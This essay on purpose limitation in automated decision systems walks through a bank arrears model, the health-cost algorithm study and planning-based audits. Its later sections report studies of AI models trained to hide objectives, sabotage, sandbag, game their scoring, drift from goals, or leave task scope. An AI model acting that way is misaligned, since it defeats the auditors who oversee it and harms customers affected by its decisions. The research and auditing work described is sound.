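The best argument for banning systems from proposing purposes is that human approval may fail in practice. A system could produce more proposals than anyone can assess, and if its training rewarded accepted proposals, it might learn to present them in ways that managers like. The system would then effectively be setting the purposes. If an organisation can't show that its managers ever reject a proposal, a regulator would have good reason to forbid the organisation's systems from making them, though limiting the number of proposals might be enough.

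It is harder to justify letting a system act on new purposes without approval, as Dubai's general rule allows within principles and constraints set by people. This could be harmless if, say, the bank's system started finding customers who had paid the same fee twice and refunding them. But the main reason to let systems define purposes is that they may find uses nobody foresaw, and people can write constraints only against the harmful uses they foresee. Any such freedom should therefore be limited to processing where an unforeseen purpose could do little damage.

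## How can an approved purpose be traced into the system's design?

A bank can build a system that serves a different purpose from the one a manager approved. An assessor with access to the bank's documents and code can detect this by tracing the approved purpose through each design decision to find where the system stops serving it.

Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) says that traceability requires an organisation to establish how and for what purpose it created a system, and how the system worked. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) found that AI systems lacked such records, and suggested audit trails that could begin with the definition of the problem and purpose. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives more detail on the records an organisation has to keep, including who changed which configuration, on which model version, and with what approvals.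 Certifiers ask for some of the same documents.

### Seven links from purpose to performance

The table below presents the design as a chain of seven links and uses some terms from machine learning. A training label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict from past cases. The loss is a number that training lowers, usually a measure of how wrong the predictions are, and a reward is a number that training raises. The threshold is the score at which a prediction leads to a decision.

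| Link | What the assessor asks | Where to find the answer | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved purpose | What did people approve, and when? | Approval record, privacy notice | The wording is too broad to exclude anything |
| Decision to be made | What will happen to a person because of the output? | Process description, staff instructions | The output also feeds a decision that nobody approved |
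| Quantity predicted | What does the decision-maker need to know, and does the model estimate that? | Model specification | The specification says "risk" without saying of what |
| Training label | Which recorded variable stands in for that quantity? | Data dictionary, code that builds the training set | The variable is convenient but means different things for different groups |
| Loss or reward | Which errors does training penalise, and how heavily? | Training code and configuration | Harm to customers has no weight |
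| Threshold | Who falls on each side, and why there? | Deployment settings, policy papers | Staff move it later without approval |
| Performance measure | What counts as success, and for whom? | Test reports, management dashboards | It repeats the label and so shares its faults |

The date a purpose was recorded matters as well as its wording. PANELFIT's *Purpose limitation*, guidance from a European research project, advises controllers to determine the purpose at the outset of training or deployment and to reassess it if the system produces unexpected results. If the bank wrote down its purpose a month after training the model, the document may only describe what the model turned out to do.

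The assessor also needs to read the code, because people often describe a model loosely. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health-care organisations, gives a hypothetical example in which a team leader says that an algorithm predicts "risk". The assessor has to go through the developer's promotional material to learn that it predicts each patient's medical costs over the next year.

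### Where the bank's chain breaks

The first two links are in place at the bank. Management approved the purpose "to offer affordable repayment plans to customers in arrears" before the developers built anything, and the decision is which customers should receive an offer. In this example, the bank has enough staff to run 500 plans at a time.

The design departs from the approved purpose in what the system predicts. The developers chose to predict how likely each customer is to keep a plan for six months, but the bank needs to know how much difference a plan would make. For example, a customer with steady wages who forgot a payment while moving house will keep almost any plan, but would have caught up without one.

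After that, every link is consistent with the one before. The label is "plan kept for six months", which the bank has on file for all its past plans. The loss penalises wrong predictions of that label, the threshold admits the 500 customers with the highest scores, and the performance measure is the share of plans kept. An assessor who started at the label would see a competently built model and probably approve it.

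The following numbers are invented. Of 1,000 customers in arrears, 400 would catch up within six months without help and 600 would not. The bank replaces an earlier version of the system with one that predicts the label better:

| | Earlier version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Plans offered to customers who would have caught up anyway | 100 | 400 |
| Plans these customers kept | 95 | 380 |
| Plans offered to customers who would not have caught up | 400 | 100 |
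| Plans these customers kept | 240 | 70 |
| Share of all 500 plans kept | 67% | 90% |
| Customers who needed a plan and kept it | 240 | 70 |

The performance measure, the share of plans kept, improves by 23 percentage points, while 170 fewer people in need get a plan that works for them. The number of plans kept also rises, from 335 to 450, so using the count instead of the share would not expose the problem.

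Better records alone won't fix this, because no record shows what a customer with a plan would have done without one. The bank could study past customers who received no offer and predict who is likely to stay in arrears. That would be closer to the purpose, although some customers in the deepest trouble may be unable to keep any plan. A trial would be more reliable. When more customers qualify than the staff can handle, the bank could assign some plans by lot and compare the customers who got one with those who didn't.

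### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

American health systems made a comparable mistake on a large scale. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in *Science*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that selects patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type assess roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The algorithm's purpose was to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its training label was each patient's total medical spending.

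The researchers had access to the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective, which outsiders seldom get, and could link them to patients' medical records. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They compared the actual health of patients with the same risk score.

The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Measures of blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The disparity arose because care for Black patients cost about $1,801 less per year than care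 for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill Black patients were.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in their label. When the label was total cost, 14.1 per cent of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black. The share rose to 21.0 per cent when the label was avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays, and nearly doubled to 26.7 per cent when it was active chronic conditions.

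The larger change reported in the study's abstract, from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This indicates how large the disparity was, but no model retrained on a new label achieved that change.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal risk scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

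Human review corrected very little of this. Doctors received extra information about patients above the 55th percentile and could consider them for the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black; the figure would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked patients at random within each level of risk. A bank that relies on its staff to catch a badly chosen label should probably expect a similar result.

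The programme was partly meant to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that this made predicting cost a reasonable choice for the manufacturer. If the hospital had approved "to reduce spending" as the purpose, the label would have been easier to justify. It still would not have been ideal, because these programmes mainly prevent emergencies and increase some other costs. An assessor therefore needs a precisely worded purpose to judge a label.

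Even chronic conditions measure need rather than benefit. Obermeyer and colleagues note that finding the patients who would benefit most is a difficult causal problem, which health systems avoid by assuming that the neediest patients benefit most. That assumption seems plausible for extra nursing care. The bank's developers in effect assumed nearly the opposite, that the customers most likely to succeed with a plan should have one.

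### Construct validity

Social scientists have a name for the property that both labels lacked. Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures what it claims to capture. The "construct" is something that nobody can observe directly, such as health need, teacher effectiveness or, in the bank's case, the help that a plan gives a customer. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the idea into the study of automated decisions and divided it into seven aspects. Applied to "plans kept for six months" as a measure of help, they lead to these questions:

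- Face validity: do the results look plausible? They do, which is why the measure could get through a management meeting.
- Content validity: does the measure cover everything relevant and nothing else? It ignores whether the customer needed a plan, and whether she kept it only by borrowing elsewhere.
- Convergent validity: does it agree with other measures that already have good support? The bank could ask debt advisers to assess a sample of customers independently.
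- Discriminant validity: does it vary with something it shouldn't be measuring? It probably follows steady wages too closely.
- Predictive validity: does it predict related outcomes that were not part of it, such as fewer unpaid bills a year later?
- Hypothesis validity: does it support what people already have reason to believe, for example that a plan helps more after a job loss than after a forgotten payment?
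- Consequential validity: what happens when the bank acts on it? Customers with irregular pay lose access to plans.

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree that someone has to argue for, so an assessor should ask the bank for a written argument with evidence rather than a yes-or-no answer. They also warn that agreement between two measures can mislead if both have the same fault. If the bank bought a second model that had also been trained on kept plans, the two scores might agree closely and both favour people who don't need help.

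A measure should also be repeatable, giving much the same answer at different times if the thing measured hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite Human Rights Watch's findings on Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The system added up wages over a monthly period that began when a person submitted a claim. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would then receive too little benefit. The bank's income estimate could go wrong in the same way and lead to an instalment the customer can't afford.

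The same questions apply when language models judge other systems' output. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines this practice using Jacobs and Wallach's framework. If the bank used a language model to rate the affordability of its plans, the ratings would be another proxy, and the bank would need evidence that they tracked affordability.

### What later audits found

Members of the same research group then looked for mismatched labels in other health-care organisations. The *Playbook* lists six kinds of algorithm, including care management, and rates the risk of bias as high for each. One kind predicts which patients will miss appointments. A clinic wants to know who will stay away by choice, but the data also include people who couldn't get there. The ratings are mostly hypotheses based on comparing each algorithm's purpose with its label. For emergency triage, however, the researchers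 tested the mismatch at one medical centre and found that the existing method caught critical conditions much more often in White patients than in Black patients.

SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of symposium slides from 2023, reports that a group of auditors found bias "almost everywhere we looked", could fix almost all of it by retraining on a less biased target, and commonly found that no one knew which algorithms an organisation was using. The slides don't give the number of algorithms examined or the method for choosing them, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Not knowing which algorithms are in use may matter most for purpose limitation, because nobody can trace a purpose into a system they don't know about.

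Other researchers have tried to make these checks routine. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a question on whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a statistical method, AEquity, on the health-cost case and reported that it could identify the less biased label from 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data, but someone still had to propose the alternative labels. According to the *Playbook*, basic automated checks cannot reveal a wrong target, because a person must first say what the right one would be. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, an audit from 2024, found no agreed quantitative method for routinely assessing models in use.

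The fault can lie in the inputs rather than the label. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) traced one disparity to medical records that captured family history less completely for Black patients. A model that took race into account placed more Black patients in the high-risk group than one that ignored it.

A bad label can also turn useful data into harmful data. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of predicting crime from arrests. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of them. But a model trained on arrests will use the neighbourhood to predict a higher risk for that person.

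They prove a general condition for this in models that are linear in some extra piece of information. If, with the other inputs held fixed, that information is correlated positively with the proxy and negatively with the true outcome, or the reverse, leaving it out gives better predictions of the true outcome on average, even though including it gives better predictions of the proxy.

The bank's wage data may well meet this condition. Steady wages make a customer more likely to keep to a plan and less likely to need one. The bank still needs income figures to set instalments, but using them to choose who gets a plan could make the choice worse. An assessor should therefore be sceptical when a bank justifies extra data by showing that they improve accuracy, unless the bank also shows that it is predicting the right thing.

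### What designers wrote and what the system does

The audit depends on honest records. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites research in which most respondents who noticed a change from accountability record-keeping thought it was positive, but some described colleagues who falsified records or adjusted their timing or content. Version control makes backdating harder. A bank can also automatically block a release when part of the chain is missing. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) proposes a similar check, which stops software from moving to the next stage if a required relationship is missing from its records. Such a check can confirm that a document links the label to the purpose, but not that the document's reasoning is sound.

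Even a complete and accurate chain describes only what the designers chose, and a trained model can acquire objectives that nobody wrote down. If the bank's model relied on pharmacy payments, the specification and training code would show only that card payments were among the inputs. The assessor would have to examine the trained model to learn how it used those payments.

For an AI agent, most of the chain may not exist at the bank. If a manager tells a general-purpose agent to "improve results in arrears cases", the bank has chosen no label, loss or threshold, and the supplier trained the underlying model for other reasons. The assessor can compare the instruction with the approved purpose and check which records and tools the agent may use. This instruction is broader than the purpose, so the assessor would find a fault before the agent did anything. But even an instruction that matched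 the purpose wouldn't determine which steps the agent took.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) therefore calls for a record of each task, in addition to general information about how the agent makes decisions. The record should contain the relevant circumstances at each decision, the options the agent considered, the option it chose, its justification, and the results. An assessor could then see that the agent had ranked customers for loans on a particular afternoon, which no design document would mention. The agent's stated justification is harder to rely on, since the agent may not have acted for that reason.

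## Can behaviour prove which purpose an action served?

An agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so an assessor could try to infer an action's purpose from a log of what the agent did instead. This works better for ruling a purpose out than for confirming one.

### An action as part of a plan

Software that enforces purpose restrictions has mostly relied on labels. Someone marks a set of records "billing", and the program checks that whoever opens them has a matching label. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) lists the lack of meaning behind such labels as one of the most serious problems in the field.

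*Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) proposes that an action is for a purpose if and only if it is part of a plan for satisfying that purpose as well as possible. A doctor who orders a test to reach a diagnosis orders it for the purpose of treatment even if the test fails, because the purpose depends on the plan rather than the outcome.

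They tested the planning account against ordinary usage in a survey of paid online participants, 187 of whom passed the attention checks. Each participant read four versions of a story about a hospital whose staff may share records with an outside specialist only for treatment. In one version, a case worker planned to treat the patient but the specialist failed, and 95 per cent thought the case worker had obeyed the policy. In another, the case worker's only goal was to cut costs, but the treatment happened to succeed. In that version, 71 per cent thought the case worker had broken the policy and 24 per cent disagreed. The stories mentioned plans explicitly, which may have pushed people towards the planning account.

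### Markov decision processes

To apply this definition, an auditor has to know what the best plan would have been. Tschantz and colleagues calculate it with a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. It has five parts:

- States are the situations the system can be in, such as "income unknown", "income known" and "plan offered".
- Actions are the things it can do, such as checking an income or offering a plan.
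- Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state.
- Rewards are numbers that measure how far an action in a given state serves the purpose.
- A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. At 0.99, a reward that arrives one step later counts for 99 per cent of its full amount.

A strategy picks an action for every state. The value of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward that the best strategy can expect from there. The value of taking action *a* in state *s* is then

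Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state),

where r is the reward and γ the discount factor. An action is optimal if no other action in that state has a higher value.

Only the rewards in this model represent the purpose. If the auditor replaces rewards for suitable repayment plans with rewards for loan sales, the customers and records stay the same but the best strategy changes.

Tschantz and colleagues also add an action called Stop, which gives no reward and ends the task. They need it because an ordinary optimal strategy can end with pointless steps if there is no reward left for them to delay.

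### The audit, step by step

The auditor builds the model, assigns rewards for the approved purpose and gives the algorithm the log. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It checks whether the logged behaviour is possible in the model, and flags the log if not.
2. It calculates the highest achievable value of every state.
3. It compares the value of each logged action with the highest value available in that state. If the action's value is lower, it flags the action as suboptimal.
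4. It flags any action other than Stop whose value is zero or less, because the action is redundant.
5. If it has flagged nothing, the audit is inconclusive.

Suppose the bank's system scores 1 for a suitable repayment plan and 0 for an unsuitable one. A plan offered straight away has a 60 per cent chance of being suitable, and checking the customer's income first raises this to 80 per cent. The system can then read the customer's medical purchases, but this leaves the chance at 80 per cent. Each look-up subtracts 0.01 from the score, and the discount factor is 0.99.

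Checking income first is worth 0.99 × 0.80 − 0.01, or about 0.78, while an immediate offer is worth 0.60, so the best plan includes the income check. Once the system knows the income, an offer is worth 0.80. The table compares this with the value of reading the medical purchases first.

| Effect of reading medical purchases | Discount factor | Offer now | Read first, then offer | Audit of the second look-up |
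|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance stays at 80%, cost 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.800 | 0.782 | Flagged |
| Chance stays at 80%, no cost | 0.99 | 0.800 | 0.792 | Flagged |
| Chance rises to 82%, no cost | 0.99 | 0.800 | 0.812 | Passes |
| Chance rises to 82%, no cost | 0.95 | 0.800 | 0.779 | Flagged |

When the medical purchases add nothing, the look-up fails because the delay alone excludes it from every optimal plan. When they add two percentage points, the result depends on the discount factor, which the auditor has to choose. A free look-up passes only if the factor is above about 0.976. For software that reads a record in milliseconds, a realistic factor is very close to 1 and the cost is very close to zero, so almost any record with even slight predictive value will pass.

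Passing the test doesn't make the look-up lawful, because data minimisation requires the data to be necessary for the purpose, which is a much stronger condition than being useful for it. A regulator would ask whether the bank could get most of the benefit less intrusively, for instance by asking customers whether they expect their income to fall. If the purchases reveal illness, the stricter rules on health data also apply.

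The audit can even penalise a system for not making an unlawful look-up. In the third row, the algorithm flags a system that knows the income and offers a plan without reading the medical purchases, because that action is worth 0.800 when 0.812 was available. An auditor should therefore remove unlawful look-ups from the model before running the audit. A system that still made an unlawful look-up would fail at the first step.

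### Treatment or profit

In Tschantz and colleagues' main example, a hospital physician also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. Hospital policy lets him send patients' records there only for treatment. In nine cases out of ten, he can diagnose the patient from the X-ray himself. In the rest, he has to send the record to his practice, which reaches a diagnosis 80 per cent of the time.

If the log shows that the physician sent a record when the X-ray was already clear, the audit finds a violation, because sending it only delayed the diagnosis. If he sent it in a difficult case, a physician concerned only with treatment would have done the same. But so would one concerned only with money, because the practice also earned a fee. Tschantz and colleagues say that he therefore has "tenable deniability".

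They also claim that his whole strategy would be optimal for profit. This seems to be a mistake, because in their model the practice earns the same fee for a clear X-ray, so someone interested only in fees would send clear X-rays too. A few hundred ordinary cases might therefore show whether a physician is acting for treatment or profit, though one difficult case can't. Even then, a physician who collects the fee only when the referral is medically justified would behave the same as one acting only for treatment.

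The same algorithm can test a rule that forbids a purpose, such as "not for marketing". The auditor assigns rewards for loan sales and counts a log as compliant if it doesn't fit the best sales strategy. This is risky because it also clears a system that tries to sell loans but does it badly. When a log does fit the forbidden purpose, Tschantz and colleagues advise auditors to investigate only if no permitted purpose explains it equally well.

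### Information that the system saw

A list of the records a system opened doesn't show which facts it used. A query for a customer's card payments returns the pharmacy payments too, and the system may or may not act on them. Tschantz, Datta and Wing, in *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (2013), extended their method to this problem. They count an "artificially intelligent computer" among the agents an auditor might examine.

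The extended model is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent doesn't know for certain which state it is in. It assigns each state a probability, which it revises with every observation. To find out how the agent should behave without a forbidden fact, the auditor treats observations that differ only in that fact as identical, and then calculates the best strategy.

In their example, an advertising network has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing. One advertisement scores 9 with women and 3 with men, another scores the reverse, and a third scores 7 with everyone. A network that is free to look up each visitor's gender can expect a score of 9 after a one-step delay, worth 8.1 at a discount factor of 0.9. If it can't tell men from women, either of the first two advertisements scores 6 on average, so it should show everyone the third. A log in which the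 network looks up a visitor's gender and then shows her the first advertisement fails the audit.

The bank's auditor could treat pharmacy payments in the same way. Suppose the best plan for two customers who differ only in those payments is £80 a month. If the system offers one of them £60, it has probably used the forbidden fact. The auditor would have to list every such fact, though, because the system could still infer illness from anything left off the list, such as taxi fares to a hospital.

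Reviewing logs one at a time can also miss a hidden purpose when two choices are equally good. Suppose a customer can afford a payment equally well on the 1st or the 15th of the month. The system could give the 1st to people with pharmacy payments and the 15th to everyone else, and each log would pass review on its own. Using pharmacy payments this way wouldn't improve the repayment plans, so it must serve some other purpose, perhaps marking these customers for another department. Comparing many otherwise similar customers would expose the pattern.

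Tschantz and colleagues accept that this kind of audit tests only behaviour. Their stricter definition requires the agent to have actually planned without using the forbidden fact, which an auditor who sees only actions and observations can't establish.

### Many objectives fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the field that studies how to infer an objective from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified its central difficulty, which is that many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, the reward is always zero, which makes every strategy equally good.

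The Stop rule settles that case, because an agent with nothing to gain should stop at once, but it leaves many others unsettled. For example, if the bank earns a fee on each suitable repayment plan, a system whose objective is fee income will check incomes and offer plans exactly as a system whose objective is affordability would.

This assumes that the observer knows how well the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function and a "planner", the procedure that turns rewards into actions, and prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if one chooses the planner to match. Two descriptions of the bank's system illustrate the problem:

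- Its objective is to offer suitable plans, and it always takes the action that serves its objective best.
- Its objective is to offer unsuitable plans, and it always takes the action that serves its objective worst.

Both descriptions predict the same log down to the last entry, and watching the system in more situations won't separate them.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer can't rule out the second, reversed description by preferring simpler ones. If the complexity of a description is the length of the shortest program that produces it, the reversed description is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only adds two minus signs. A description in which the planner ignores all rewards and repeats the observed behaviour is probably simpler than either. Their argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, and nobody has a precise definition of one. The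 observer has to make assumptions about the agent's rationality or aims that no amount of observation can supply.

The bank acquired its system to do a job and presumably tested it, so an auditor there can fairly assume that the system doesn't consistently work against its own objective. That assumption rules out the second description but not the objective of earning fees.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much ambiguity about an agent's reward function remains even with unlimited data. If the agent always acts optimally, an observer can't rule out any reward function that makes the same actions optimal. An agent that makes small mistakes more often than serious ones reveals more, because its mistakes indicate how much each choice matters. Even then, the observer can't detect a bonus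 that the agent receives on entering a state and loses on leaving it, or a shift of reward between the possible outcomes of an action that keeps their average the same. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) applies the same kind of analysis to agents that don't discount the future at a steady rate.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless until conditions change, because until then the remaining candidates lead to the same actions. Skalse and colleagues prove that if actions start to have different effects, the old behaviour can leave the inferred reward function almost unconstrained in the new conditions. Their proof assumes that rewards may depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself. They add that nothing can be guaranteed if the agent can now reach very different states. Suppose the bank connects its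 arrears system to the loan-sales department. Until then, a system that placed some value on loan sales but had no way to make any would have produced the same logs as a system that placed no value on them.

Observing an agent under varied conditions narrows the range of purposes that could explain its behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that for one class of noisy agents, an observer can recover the reward function up to a constant from behaviour in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors. But the observer must know that the agent belongs to this class. According to AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), the usual methods for inferring rewards from behaviour assume that the behaviour is optimal apart from noise, which is wrong in most situations.

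### Acting on the result

A failed audit doesn't show what went wrong. Tschantz and colleagues give four possible explanations: the agent pursued another purpose, used information it should have ignored, relied on a different model of its surroundings, or planned badly. Bad planning is a serious possibility for AI agents built on language models, which don't calculate optimal strategies and may take steps that achieve nothing. The auditor's model may also be wrong, and the medical purchases may have helped in a way the auditor hadn't considered.

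The bank doesn't have to resolve this uncertainty to identify a breach of data minimisation. If the second look-up contributed nothing to the repayment plans, the bank processed data it didn't need, which is a breach whether the system was pursuing a hidden objective or planning badly.

The method also takes a lot of work, because the auditor needs a complete log and a model of everything the system could have done instead. Tschantz and colleagues tried it on a simplified case in which physicians decide whether to read patients' records in advance. The model had 1,088 states when it covered the physician's last two actions and 16,250 when it covered the last three. A single audit with the larger model took up to 70 minutes on a small laptop. Computers are faster now, but an office agent with email and a customer database has far more possible actions than the physician in this model.

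A more practical approach is to model one narrow decision, such as whether to open a category of records, before the system has access to them. Tschantz and colleagues used simulated logs in this way to draft a rule for physicians. If a patient had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the next to seek treatment, reading that patient's record was justified only if it helped about 9,700 times as much as general study. A hospital could turn that into an instruction not to read the records of people unlikely to become patients. The bank could run the same kind of simulation to decide whether its arrears system should ever see medical purchases.

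A log that passes shows that the system behaved as if it were pursuing the approved purpose. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that some auditors may be content with this, which seems reasonable for past processing. A customer who received a suitable plan, based on records the bank was entitled to use, has little to complain about even if the system's objective was really fee income. Someone certifying the system for the coming year needs more evidence, because the two objectives may lead to different decisions, for example if affordable plans began to cost the bank money. Ordinary logs may not cover such a period, in which case the assessor would have to create those conditions in a test.

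## What do tests of trained models and agents find?

Researchers test language models and the agents built from them, often under conditions that ordinary logs wouldn't cover. They plant an unapproved objective in a model and measure how often auditors find it, pressure agents to abandon their instructions, and compare models' answers with developers' published principles. In July 2026, during evaluations of their hacking skill, agents also left the scope of their tasks on real computer systems.

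Auditors often find planted objectives but also miss many, so finding none is fairly weak evidence that a system serves its approved purpose.

### How a system comes to pursue something nobody approved

A model can learn the wrong goal even when its developers score it correctly. Suppose the bank's developers reward a model for suitable repayment plans, and in every training case the suitable plan also has the lowest instalment. Offering a suitable plan and offering the lowest instalment then earn the same reward, so the model may learn either goal. The difference appears only when the bank uses the model for customers with large debts, for whom the lowest instalment means thirty years of interest. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It is hard to detect from records because the approved purpose, the training label and the test scores can all look right.

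The system may also exploit the scoring rule. The bank counts a plan as kept if the customer misses no instalment in the first six months. A system that schedules every first instalment for the seventh month would score 100 per cent without making any plan more affordable. In that case, the developers chose an imperfect proxy and overlooked this gap in it.

An agent may also keep the approved objective but adopt a subgoal that nobody would have approved. For example, if a customer's income is missing from the records, the agent might ask her employer about it, revealing that she is in arrears.

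Finally, an agent can start with the right objective and drift from it during a long task. For example, an agent that handles arrears cases while reading messages from the sales team might eventually start recommending loans.

These causes can overlap, and the same log may fit more than one of them, but they need different remedies. More varied training cases would help with the model that learned to minimise instalments. They would do little to prevent the letter to the employer, which the bank could stop by restricting whom the agent may contact.

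### Blind audits of models with a planted objective

Nobody knows how many ordinary models have hidden objectives, so researchers can't measure what share of them auditors find. Instead, they plant an objective in a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to look for it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), with a model they had trained to exploit its scoring and conceal that it did so. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then gave the same problem to software agents, as it reports in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Human auditors can attempt the problem only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but the test can be repeated with a new copy of an agent that doesn't.

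Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a larger collection of 56 models with 14 different planted behaviours. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They mixed two benign models with three they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work.

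| Audit | Who looked, and with what access | How often they found the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, as reported by Sheshadri and colleagues | Four human teams with auditing tools | 3 of 4 teams |
| Anthropic | One software agent with chat, a search tool for the training data, and tools for examining the model's internals | 13% of attempts |
| Anthropic | Many such agents, with their findings pooled | 42% of attempts |
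| Sheshadri and colleagues | A software agent with chat only | 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | The same agent with a tool that makes the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% of runs |
| Treutlein and colleagues | A software agent alone, from about 2,100 test conversations | 1 of 3 saboteurs |
| Treutlein and colleagues | A researcher who reviewed that agent's results for up to two hours | 3 of 3 saboteurs, with no false accusation |

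These rates aren't directly comparable. In AuditBench, for example, the agent could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right.

Some AuditBench models flatter every user, which an auditor can notice in ordinary conversation. Others show their behaviour only on particular topics, such as a model that subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to disclose these behaviours when asked. An assessor who only asked the bank's system about its purpose would therefore learn little.

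The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The agent succeeded in an average of 51.3 per cent of runs with the easiest models to audit, which had learned the behaviour from documents that described it. The average fell to 22.2 per cent with the hardest models, which had learned it from example conversations and received stronger training against disclosure. No additional tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points for these models. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which group future models will resemble, and an assessor at the bank would not know either.

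One of the 14 behaviours is especially relevant to purpose limitation. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. An auditing agent that could only chat with the model rarely found this, and tools for examining the model's internals didn't help. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the invented users kept claiming to work at Anthropic. If the bank's system steered only recently bereaved customers towards loans, an assessor who posed as an average customer would probably miss it too.

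It is unclear how much auditors gain from seeing inside a model. In Anthropic's tests, interpretability tools (which try to turn a model's internal activity into something people can read) and searching the training data were crucial. In AuditBench, the best tools for generating varied prompts did better than any interpretability tool. This may be partly because the auditing agents used the tools badly. For example, in a model that faked solutions to impossible coding tasks, one tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems. That was a good clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. More skilled auditors might gain more from the same access.

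Treutlein and colleagues' experiment shows that an audit's summary can obscure sabotage that the audit detected. The software agent almost always identified the sabotage correctly in its notes on individual conversations. But when it condensed thousands of conversations into a report and a set of average scores, the evidence against two of the three saboteurs got lost among many minor faults. The researcher found that evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. If the bank had received only the summary, it would have had no reason to reject either of those two models.

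The saboteurs were also overt, because the researchers hadn't trained them to evade an audit. Auditors can do much worse when someone has prepared the models to mislead them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team looking for models that underperformed on purpose initially classified one of five correctly and wrongly flagged all three sound models. AuditBench can't measure such false positives, since every model in it has a planted behaviour.

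In all these experiments, researchers deliberately trained the objectives into the models. This narrow training may leave clearer traces than an objective that develops gradually, which would make the published rates too optimistic. Training a model not to disclose its behaviour has the opposite effect, because a model that has merely learned the wrong goal may not tend to hide it. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

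### Goal drift during long tasks

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift in a simulated investment firm. An agent managed a portfolio with an instruction either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and the two goals required different shares. The agent then read arguments for the other goal in news articles and stakeholder emails, but none contained an instruction to change.

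The drift score compares two runs. If the agent invests 80 per cent of its budget in line with its goal when left alone and 60 per cent under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The highest possible score is 1. The researchers ran each test 20 times on four models that are now old.

The models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the instruction simply stated that the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions. Drift fell sharply when the researchers added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other consideration completely. It therefore helps to make the instruction precise as well as the purpose.

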